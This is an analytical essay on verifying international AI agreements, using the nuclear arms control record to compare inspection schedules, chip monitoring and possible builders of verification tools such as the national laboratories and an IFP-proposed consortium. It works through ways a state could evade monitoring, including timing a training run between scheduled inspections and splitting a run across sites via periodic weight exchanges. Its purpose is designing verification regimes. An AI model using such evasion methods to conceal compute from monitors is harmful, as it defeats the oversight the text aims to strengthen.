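λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect the program in that period. S is the value that the agreement creates, which the other side can share with the state as a reward and withdraw if it cheats. G is what the state gains from having the new weapon, and k is what the program costs. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain.

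Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If a secret program has a 10% chance of succeeding each month, monitors need a 33% chance of detecting it each month. If the program's chance of success is 20%, monitors need an 88% chance of detecting it. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring. This is discouraging for AI agreements, since a developer with enough chips can finish a large training run within a few months.

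The second requirement limits how open the state can safely be. An agreement is possible only if the openness needed to deter cheating is below the level at which the monitoring side would rather exploit what it learns. If monitoring revealed only whether the state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, and monitoring would never need to be perfect.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use them to help overthrow him. His obstruction convinced many people that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. By contrast, the great powers managed to limit large warships between the world wars, because each could count the others' ships through ordinary espionage.

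How much an inspection reveals depends on what else is in the building, so the exposure would be severe in a data center that mixes commercial and intelligence work. Coe and Vaynman also expect exposure to be worse for a state that controls the press and runs the relevant facilities through its military. In the reference case, China might therefore have more to lose politically, while American companies might have more trade secrets to lose because they lead the field.

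Their theory explains the 1963 talks less well. If the Soviet Union could tolerate three visits, it is hard to see how four more would have exposed anything that endangered it. Politics seems to matter in its own right, although Coe and Vaynman reply to historians such as Gallagher that domestic politics obstructs arms control only because the exposure is usually so serious. AMC Insights (2026) scored treaties on the intensity of their verification and found that agreements on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than the others. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82, while the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights, scored 36.47. AMC Insights attributes such outliers more to politics than to risk.

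### Daley's feedback loop

Daley combines the fear of exposure with the politics of doubt and argues that they reinforce each other:

1. A government that fears exposure restricts what monitors may see.
2. Restricted monitoring leaves doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Officials and legislators whose consent the agreement needs point to the doubt and demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more access, which increases the original fear.

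There is good evidence that fear of espionage restricts access. Baker notes that the Soviet Union rejected inspections in the first strategic arms talks for this reason. AI could make the fear worse. Daley points out that a series of bare reports on chip use may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyze them later with better systems. Still, governments have accepted cameras near secret centrifuges, and in 1998 the IAEA reported that no state had complained of a substantiated leak of safeguards information. But an international agency is less threatening than a rival, and in Daley's design the rival would share control of the secretariat.

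Restricted access does not always leave much doubt. The first strategic arms agreements and the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty relied on observation from outside. Observing a data center from outside would reveal little about its workload, so Daley's premise that restricted access leaves much doubt seems right for AI.

His claim that doubt raises the standard is the weakest of his claims as a general rule. The United States cut its demand from 20 inspections to seven while plenty of doubt remained. Still, politicians sometimes ask for more than verification needs. The chief US negotiator of New START later wrote that the treaty did not need exchanges of missile test data, but the negotiators included them because some senators insisted. Secrecy makes such demands hard to answer. *Politics of verification*, from the Cold War, describes supporters who boasted that satellites could read Soviet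 license plates and opponents who imagined terrifying violations, while the public had few facts to judge either.

Whether a higher standard requires more access depends on the tools. In 1962 the Soviet Union offered to host automatic seismic stations. Kennedy replied that his scientists would need far more than the two or three Khrushchev had mentioned, and his science adviser thought that even that many could not replace inspections, because Americans knew so little about Soviet earthquakes. The scanner at Votkinsk let inspectors examine missiles without opening their canisters. Better analysis lets monitors learn more about compliance from the same access, but also more about unrelated matters. A sealed power sensor that reports only a verdict would probably help more than it exposed. Detailed chip logs may expose more than they help, and nobody has measured this tradeoff for a whole monitoring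 system.

The loop is therefore a risk, not a certainty, and Daley's remedies are meant to slow it. The first is what he calls filterability. Before the agreement starts, a technical body would work out what each monitoring channel reveals beyond compliance, including when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its output with other data. The body would also limit how long monitors keep the data. Daley cites research that measured and reduced such leakage in six narrow tasks, but says this is far from showing that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. Rules on monitoring channels also cannot control what intelligence agencies learn by other means.

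The second remedy is to test claims of evasion before they are used in political arguments. Both sides would agree in advance on which threats to test, disclose who funds the tests, have others repeat them and publish the uncertainty in the results. A legislator who demanded more access would then have to point to a tested method of cheating. This might have helped in 1963, when both camps were arguing about hiding explosions in underground cavities, which nobody had tried. Testing would not settle how much risk to accept.

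### How quickly inspectors must find cheating

The IAEA bases its inspection deadlines on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into a weapon. Baker gives the usual intervals between inspections as one month for separated plutonium, which a state could make into a bomb within weeks; three months for plutonium in spent fuel, which must first be extracted; and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment. Critics say the longer intervals are out of date because modern centrifuges enrich uranium much faster.

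For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion. It accepts a lower chance and allows more time for detection in a state where it has concluded that no secret facilities exist, since the state would have no secret place to process diverted material.

For a training run, the equivalent period starts when the run begins and ends when the developer has a usable model. The run in the reference case takes about 90 days on 32,000 of the slower chips, or 29 days on 100,000. If inspectors came on a fixed monthly schedule, a cheater could start the shorter run after one visit and finish before the next. Unannounced visits would be better, but they would have to be frequent:

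| Average time between unannounced visits | Chance of a visit during a 29-day run | Chance during a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 month | 62% | 95% |
| 3 months | 28% | 63% |
| 1 year | 8% | 22% |

These figures assume that the site is on the inspectors' list and that the inspectors would recognize the run when they saw it. They would also need time to act, and confirming the leak at Thorp took a month. With monthly visits, inspectors who caught the 90-day run would have about 65 days left on average before it finished, but those who caught the 29-day run would have about 17.

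A partly trained model may also be useful before the run ends, so the deadline for detecting cheating could be earlier. Daley therefore wants chips to report on their work during training, with a fast procedure for challenging suspicious results. Continuous monitoring would remove the gaps between visits, but investigations would still take time.

### What a late discovery is worth

Daley writes that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning." That distinction is less sharp for nuclear weapons. In the early 1990s the IAEA found that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it had declared. The plutonium already existed, but a later agreement probably still slowed the program, because a reactor can be shut down before it makes more.

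Under the INF Treaty, the United States accused Russia of developing a banned missile about five years after the work began. Baker tentatively considers the monitoring adequate anyway, because the missile's test program continued for about two more years, and five years after the accusation Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. Building a missile force takes years, so the United States had time to respond. But if a secretly trained model were found only after five years, it would probably be obsolete, and its owner would already have had all the benefit.

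A discovery within weeks of the run's end would be more useful. Suppose that monitors found the run 30 days after it finished and that the other government immediately began one of the same size. With 32,000 chips, it would catch up about four months after the cheater finished, and with 100,000 chips about two months after, assuming its developers could match the cheater's methods. A government that expected a short lead to be temporary could accept such a delay. If it feared that the cheater would use those months to build a decisive advantage, the discovery would come too late to meet Nitze's test.

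Late discovery can also deter cheating, because a state that values the agreement loses it once the violation is discovered, even if it keeps the AI model. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, the penalty applies even when the other side learns of a secret program only because it has succeeded. But a secret AI model gives no sign of success comparable to a nuclear test, so its owner might face no penalty for a long time.

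### What the nuclear record suggests for AI

Mauricio Baker reads the history more hopefully. He divides nuclear agreements into those that stop countries acquiring weapons, those that limit American and Russian missiles, and those that ban tests. In each group, he finds no known major failure of the strongest widely used monitoring system. The major failures occurred in weaker, earlier systems, above all the safeguards that missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. He also finds no case of a state diverting a bomb's worth of material from a facility under full safeguards.

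States accepted a good deal of intrusion to verify arms control agreements. New START inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while soft covers hid the warheads' shape. The bilateral treaties that provided for inspections allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, small by the standards of either the nuclear or the AI industry. Governments also kept exceptions. Under START, either side could suspend almost the whole monitoring system if it dispersed its forces in a crisis, which is when the other side would most want to monitor them.

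For each main objection to verifying AI agreements, Baker asks whether some nuclear system overcame one at least as serious. He concludes that nuclear systems did so for secrecy, cost, and the lack of legal authority and precedent, and that AI verification could too if governments develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing what they compute and set up a limited system early, with authority to expand. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, and after Iraq it quickly adopted the changes its board could approve by majority vote, while those that needed each state's ratification took years longer.

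The advice to start early seems sound even if the rest is wrong, but the optimism depends on the first preparation, a problem researchers have not solved. For each objection, Baker finds a nuclear system that overcame it, but no single system overcame them all. The IAEA mostly inspects civilian plants in states that have given up nuclear weapons, while the American and Russian inspectors counted missiles and stayed out of the laboratories. An AI agreement would require great powers to open commercial facilities that also do secret government work.

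The absence of known failures is also weak evidence when few states have tried to cheat. Baker acknowledges this but doubts that many secret programs have gone unnoticed, because governments tend to announce nuclear weapons and a hidden bomb deters no one. By contrast, an AI model that helps a government break into foreign networks is more useful if nobody knows about it. The strongest nuclear verification system has also left questions open. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with the Additional Protocol in force.

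Fujimoto and Benz reach the opposite conclusion from Baker and call arms control unprepared for advanced AI. They point out that nuclear inspectors have physical quantities to measure. This matters most for promises about how a model behaves, and less for promises about compute, which leaves physical traces. Their other objection, taken from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, applies to both kinds of promise. Nuclear weapons developed over decades, while AI may change substantially during a single negotiation. Nuclear safeguards improved only after Iraq had come close to a bomb, and governments might not get the chance to learn from a similar failure with AI.

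The most serious objection concerns what happens after detection. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF case partly supports this. The United States detected the missile and said so publicly, but Russia still deployed it, and the treaty ended when the United States withdrew. Baker can fairly count the detection as a success for monitoring, but it did not restore compliance. In a debate on abolishing nuclear weapons, the Carnegie Endowment (2010) argued that even perfect verification would leave the problem of deterring and defeating a violator.

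Daley proposes escalating consequences, starting with closer inspection and going up to the loss of reciprocal market access. Because a run may take 29 days, closer inspection would have to begin while inspectors were still unsure what they had found. Governments would need to agree beforehand that a suspicious reading is enough to trigger an inspection, and accept that some inspections would find nothing wrong.

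## Who should build verification tools for AI

Inspectors who want to catch a 29-day training run need monitoring devices that nobody has finished building. In August 2026 IFP reported that no organization had a mandate to make sure such devices would be ready if governments needed them soon. The national laboratories are an obvious candidate, and the argument for them has four premises:

1. The tools must exist before governments can reach an agreement.
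2. The laboratories have expertise in building such tools.
3. That expertise carries over from nuclear weapons to AI.
4. No other organization is better placed.

The argument depends on all four premises. If the tools could wait, nobody would need to choose a builder soon. If a better organization existed, the laboratories might still deserve a smaller part of the work.

### Do the tools have to come first?

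IFP cites nuclear arms control as a reason to start work on verification tools early, because governments often wanted a way to verify an arms agreement before they would sign it. It expects that, with today's tools, a reliable international agreement on AI would require intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers. Better tools would let governments restrict the most dangerous activities and leave the rest alone.

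The nuclear record supports the weaker claim that governments sign agreements that suit the verification tools they have. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests, and American inspectors at Votkinsk started work long before their scanner was ready. Missing tools do not prevent every agreement, but they limit what an agreement can cover.

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats the AI dialogue and incident channel between the United States and China as confidence-building measures, not arms control. Governments can talk and report incidents without new tools, but they could not enforce the reference case that way.

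A better reason to start early is the time that development takes. The START tagging program took about six years, but if an alarming incident persuaded governments to seek an agreement on AI, they would probably want it within months.

However, people who build tools before an agreement have to guess its terms. Amodo gives three examples of claims a developer might need to prove: that a set of chips is running only inference, that a model in use has passed certain tests, or that training used the agreed code and data. Proving these claims takes different combinations of devices, and Amodo says it wants guidance from governments and companies on which claims matter most. A laboratory could perfect a power meter and then find that the negotiators cared mainly about training data.

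Building a tool that no agreement ends up using would not cost much. The START tags, which the treaty never used, cost about $5 million a year at the prices of the time. Some devices, such as protected network taps and small secure clusters for re-running declared work, would be useful under almost any agreement. It makes sense to build those first and leave the specialized tools until governments have said what they want.

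### Sandia as a candidate

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes placing a verification project inside one of the Department of Energy's laboratories. She names Sandia as a possible host because it already lists "Remote Sensing and Verification" among its priority research areas. The proposal is one of seven safety features she suggests for a hypothetical government project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive area. She takes no position on whether the government should start an AGI project.

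Her main reason is to preserve the option of slowing AI development. If the United States and China both became convinced that further development was dangerous, each would slow down only if it could check that the other had too. The laboratory would adapt existing methods and invent new ones. For example, its researchers could study whether energy monitoring can reveal an unauthorized training run, or whether remote sensing can find undeclared data centers.

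She would keep the verification team outside the core AGI project and give it less strict security clearances, because she thinks verification tools are less sensitive than the models and can be developed separately. Looser security would make it easier to fit the team into an existing laboratory and to work with foreign partners such as the UK's Safeguarded AI program. She cites the Joint Verification Experiment and the test-ban monitoring network as evidence that rivals can cooperate on verification.

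The design of a network tap need not be secret, and both sides would have to study it anyway. But ways of defeating the tap are sensitive, because a government could use them to cheat. The laboratories kept most of their attacks on the START tags secret for a similar reason. A verification project would probably need an open group to design devices and a group with security clearances to attack them.

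Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't think the laboratory's existing methods would be enough, because past computation leaves no physical trace of whether it was allowed. She therefore wants tools that monitor computation as it happens and ideally block violations. The main candidates are controls built into chips, such as a license requirement or a limit on how many chips can work together. She cites an estimate in a RAND report that such controls would take several years, and an estimate in another that about 18 months of concerted work could produce good prototypes of a programmable version.

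Her proposal gives the laboratories a central role, but for this part she would have the government give Nvidia a defense contract. The government could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets it require companies to put defense orders first. However, controls that Nvidia designed for the American military would do little to reassure Beijing, which is already suspicious of the company's chips.

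### Keeping arms control skills without a treaty

NNSA was worried about losing its arms control expertise before anyone proposed using it for AI. In 2022 it started an arms control initiative to find new ways of monitoring warheads. Jill Hruby, then its administrator, called the existing monitoring technologies "pretty old," according to Breaking Defense's *Amid geopolitical instability, NNSA looks to industry for new arms control verification*. NNSA asked industry for ideas that used satellites, AI, robotics and secure communications, and planned a testbed where it could compare them on equal terms.

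The initiative was also meant to protect the workforce. "Arms control comes and goes," Hruby said, and NNSA had to keep people who understood missiles, warheads and how militaries store them. She did not expect new agreements in the near term. Her model was the Stockpile Stewardship Program, through which the laboratories maintain nuclear weapons without explosive tests. Verification specialists could likewise keep their skills through experiments and exercises while there was no treaty to verify.

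New START then expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists two main obstacles to extending it: Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern that the US arsenal was too small given China's buildup. It also expresses doubt that governments can rebuild the old treaty system now that there are three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes.

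The skills most at risk of being lost are those for inspections between rivals. The IAEA still needs inspectors and instruments, and NNSA still pays for research on detecting nuclear tests, such as the tunnel explosion of September 2026. Young scientists can learn how a seal works from a colleague or a manual, but they learn to deal with a suspicious host mainly by doing it. A US-China agreement on AI would need people with these inspection skills.

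This gives the laboratories a good reason to want the AI work, since their specialists would have a current problem to work on. It does not show that they would do the work well. The longer the government waits, the fewer people with inspection experience will be available.

Any AI project would also have to compete with NNSA's other priorities for staff. The summer 2026 issue of NNSA's nonproliferation newsletter is devoted to the nonproliferation office's support for American energy production. The office's staff have helped ten US companies build safeguards and security into designs for new reactors and fuel plants, and several of those companies later hired their own specialists. The newsletter describes a growing nuclear industry that needs these specialists. In 2022, Hruby called the period the most demanding for the weapons complex since the Manhattan Project.

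### What the laboratories know about AI and chips

The weapons laboratories already work with AI companies. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at Livermore and Sandia, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). Salem reported in August, in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (2025), that NNSA and Anthropic were building a tool to detect when an AI model gives out knowledge that could help someone misuse nuclear weapons technology.

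This work gives the laboratories practice in combining a company's models with government secrets. It is far from verifying an agreement, because the company is a willing partner and the laboratories examine a model's outputs rather than the amount of computing used to train it.

Sandia's skill with chips is closer to what inspectors would need. AFCEA's *Sandia Leans Into Artificial Intelligence* describes a center at the laboratory for detecting counterfeit microelectronics. Sandia's director, Laura McGill, says the laboratory must preserve its ability to check that commercial chips are "free of vulnerabilities." Inspectors would have the same concern about a monitor that a rival had helped make. Sandia's specialists could take apart a random sample of monitors and compare their circuits with the agreed design.

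Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore have also trained a model together without sharing their data, as Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes. Each laboratory trained a copy of the same model on its own computers. After each phase, software collected the three sets of weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned), averaged them and sent the result back for the next phase. The laboratories signed a single memorandum covering data management and the transfer of weights. NNSA's supercomputing program paid for the project.

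The project was tiny by commercial standards. Sandia National Laboratories (2026) lists openly available starting models with up to 70 billion weights and a public dataset of about 2 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations for each weight and each token:

operations = 6 × weights × tokens = 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^20

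One pass through this dataset with the largest model therefore takes about 120,000 times less computation than the threshold in the reference case. A hundred of the slower chips used in the earlier examples could do it in about six hours. Larger projects are possible. In December 2024, Sandia National Laboratories and the chip company Cerebras demonstrated the training of a model with a trillion weights, according to a list of AI work published by Sandia. This demonstrated a method, whereas the leading companies keep tens of thousands of chips working on one job for three months.

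The three-laboratory project may still be valuable for verification, because it used a technique that a cheater might use to split a run across sites. At two bytes per weight, a copy of the 70-billion-weight model is 140 gigabytes, which an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second could send in about 19 minutes. A cheater who exchanged weights only occasionally would therefore not need an unusually fast link between sites.

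Training usually becomes less efficient when sites exchange weights less often, and a small pilot cannot show how much efficiency a leading model would lose. The laboratories could measure this loss by repeating the experiment with larger models and fewer exchanges. Inspectors would then know how slow a link must be to prevent a run from being split across sites. The laboratories could also record power use and network traffic at all three sites, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp worked with a single chip, as did Kimpson.

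Some laboratory staff think the laboratories are badly prepared for advanced AI. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) write from Los Alamos that the government has little ability to use the most powerful models for many important defense needs. They mainly blame a lack of computing infrastructure and slow purchasing rules. They also describe deep structural and cultural barriers inside the laboratories, and propose a separate organization within them that could move faster.

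The paper does not include verifying AI agreements among its priorities. For the near term, it recommends explaining the threats more clearly, building a large computing facility to study them, and changing how laboratory staff work. It favors exploring treaties on military uses of AI but gives the laboratories no role in checking compliance. Its three authors, two at Los Alamos and one a guest scientist there, do not speak for the laboratories. Still, the paper suggests that the laboratories' verification experts would not work on AI agreements unless someone asked them to.

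Running a supercomputer also only partly prepares a laboratory to inspect a commercial data center. A laboratory knows its users and controls its machines, whereas a cloud company rents chips to strangers, keeps their data private, runs many kinds of work and has staff replacing parts every day. Laboratory staff would need to learn what is normal at such a site before they could recognize something suspicious.

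### The Institute for Progress plan

The Institute for Progress (IFP) instead wants the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, to lead an AI Verification Consortium jointly with companies. The consortium would decide what might need to be checked under agreements and by when, plan the development of the technology, and give grants to the teams that build it. It would also advise American diplomats on what is feasible.

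IFP accepts that philanthropists could run the consortium without the government, but gives three reasons for government involvement. Government leadership may be necessary to get rival AI companies to cooperate. The government knows which checks an international agreement would require. Its participation from the start would also make the results more credible.

The consortium would spend its effort on three main projects:

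- **Testbeds.** Developers need hardware that they can modify and break. A complete rack of advanced AI servers can cost over $3 million, and IFP thinks an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. It hopes that companies will donate much of the equipment.
- **Prizes.** Small prizes would reward solutions to well-defined problems, such as identifying a workload from power data or producing cryptographic proofs more quickly. The larger contest, with its mock agreements, would use clusters that draw less than 1 MW. The law already lets federal agencies hold prize competitions with private money.
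- **A verifiable data center.** A device that works alone may fail when engineers combine it with others. The consortium would build a pilot site to show that a complete system can run advanced AI work at a reasonable cost, and intelligence agencies would try to evade its checks.

IFP would also start two separate programs. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, would fund complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation would fund the underlying science. IFP wants several attempts in parallel because DARPA knows national security better than an industry consortium does, and the foundation has stronger ties with universities.

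The field is small enough that modest spending could change it. IFP estimates that it has roughly 50 people. If each cost $400,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, the field would cost $20 million a year. A single national laboratory could double the field's size by assigning 50 people. Laboratory staff would probably need time to learn about AI data centers, but the field needs people who know how to defeat a seal as well as people who know how chips communicate.

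IFP's chapter on verification technology never mentions the national laboratories, even though it takes Project Vela as a model and the laboratories built the sensors for Vela's satellites. Some of the laboratories' skills would be hard to find elsewhere, such as long experience trying to defeat monitoring equipment that an adversary controls. IFP expects intelligence agencies, which know how to break into systems, to supply the attackers for the pilot data center, but the laboratories have more practice deciding whether a monitoring device is good enough for a treaty.

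The consortium's membership is a more serious problem. AI companies have the chips, the engineers and the knowledge of normal operations, so the work would be slow without them. But any agreement would also apply to them. A company could steer the consortium towards checks that place little burden on it, or report that a strict one was impractical. The contest would help, since the prizes reward teams for exposing one another, but people with no stake in the result would still need to set the goals.

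CAISI is used to working with companies. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, through a partnership with what appears to be CAISI, though FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) gives the center's initials as CAISSI. Testing a model's knowledge of chemistry is a different job from building a device to withstand a foreign government. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year to strengthen it.

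### No visible laboratory program yet

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a laboratory project, budget line or bill devoted to verifying international AI agreements. Secret work may exist, and a small project could be included in NNSA's detailed budget request or the annual defense authorization bill without attracting news coverage. The work the government has announced has other purposes.

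The Energy Department's largest AI effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump established in November 2025 to speed up scientific research. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) describes work on fusion, geothermal energy, enzymes, particle physics and quantum computing. One project, led by Argonne, includes "verification," but only in the sense of checking that scientific software works correctly.

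These awards average about $13 million. Two or three might pay for the kind of prototyping cluster IFP describes, so the department could afford verification work. New money is less certain. By late November Congress had not passed a 2027 budget for the mission, and both chambers had rejected a White House request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office in the department. A temporary measure kept funding at 2026 levels until December 11, and such measures usually prevent agencies from starting new programs.

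Four legislative proposals are relevant. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a program in the Energy Department to test the most powerful models before release. Developers above a compute threshold would have to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend how the government should oversee advanced AI, including the monitoring of hardware and compute, according to a summary by Congress Docket. That monitoring would apply to American developers, but the department would still have to learn to measure the compute in a training run, the quantity the reference case depends on.

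The other three proposals have less to do with verifying international agreements. A July 2026 House bill would have NNSA set up an AI nuclear evaluation program (ExchangeMonitor, *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee*, 2026). A 2026 bill published by the Senate Commerce Committee covers voluntary standards and AI testbeds, including one shared with the Energy Department. A June draft would have CAISI license "independent verification organizations" to audit whether American developers obeyed transparency rules (Nextgov, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Auditors with legal authority over domestic companies do not need equipment that can withstand tampering by a foreign state.

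### Dividing the work

The government can give different tasks to the laboratories and a consortium, so it does not entirely have to choose between them. During the START program, some laboratories built tags and others attacked them, while the Department of Energy and the Pentagon paid. A similar arrangement already exists for AI on a small scale. A joint Sandia and Livermore team worked with the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) to test a language model for biosafety risks. Sandia described the pilot, which followed an October 2024 national security memorandum, as a success. The Commerce Department supplied the AI safety mandate, and the laboratories supplied people who understood dangerous technology and could work with secrets.

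The main options compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory leads | Stable staff, secrecy, experience of hostile testing | Little knowledge of commercial data centers; China would see a nuclear weapons laboratory |
| An agency funds, laboratories build and test | Laboratories can attack one another's devices | Depends on the agency knowing what to ask for; companies join late |
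| CAISI and companies lead | Hardware, engineers, knowledge of normal operations | Companies help design their own monitoring |
| Consortium builds, laboratories attack | Builders and testers have different interests | Two departments must cooperate, and some test results will be secret |
| A new laboratory under the Commerce Department | Can hire AI engineers and start without a weapons role | Has to build up experience of hostile testing |

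The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new laboratory, sponsored by the Commerce Department, to work on AI science, standards, security risks and export controls. The federation argues that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for these tasks. Verifying agreements is not one of the four main tasks, though it would fit with them. A new institution would probably also take longer to set up than an arrangement between existing ones.

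Letting the consortium build devices and the laboratories attack them looks like the best of these arrangements. The laboratories are unusually good at such attacks, and the consortium's members work with chips and data centers every day. It also reduces the conflict of interest, because a company could not approve its own device. However, the laboratories would need to keep some distance from the companies. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* reports that Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million to develop AI models with industry. A laboratory that depended on AI companies for models and funding might hesitate to fail their devices.

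CSIS also warns that staff often do AI work on networks less protected than those for nuclear weapons. If a foreign government broke into one to steal a company's model, American officials might mistake the theft for spying on the nuclear arsenal and respond more forcefully. This is a reason to put any shared testbed, especially one that Chinese engineers might visit, away from the weapons sites.

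Secrecy would be the hardest problem. If laboratory staff defeated a network tap with a classified technique, they could not explain the flaw to company engineers who lacked clearances. The government could clear a few engineers from each company, or the laboratories could report only that the tap had failed and let the engineers try again. Clearing people takes time, but fixing the tap without knowing the flaw would probably take longer.

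Chinese officials would also give little weight to an American laboratory's approval, so Chinese specialists would have to try to defeat the same devices themselves. If each country's team has a 60% chance of finding a given flaw and the two work independently, there is a 16% chance that both miss it. But each team has a reason not to report a flaw it finds, because its own government might want to exploit it. That government would have to weigh the advantage against the risk that its rival had found the same flaw. Prizes for reported flaws would motivate private teams more than government ones. Shih and colleagues treat research that both countries can trust as a separate subject, and say that workable arrangements will require public authorities as well as industry.

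A small trial could start before any of this. CAISI could ask Sandia or Livermore to attack the devices that Amodo and Lucid Computing are already testing, on a cluster that a laboratory controls, and publish how many attacks succeeded. The trial would show how well the laboratories' experience applies to AI hardware. The 2024 memorandum is a precedent for a president requesting such work directly, but the Trump administration had announced no similar request for verification tools by early December 2026.
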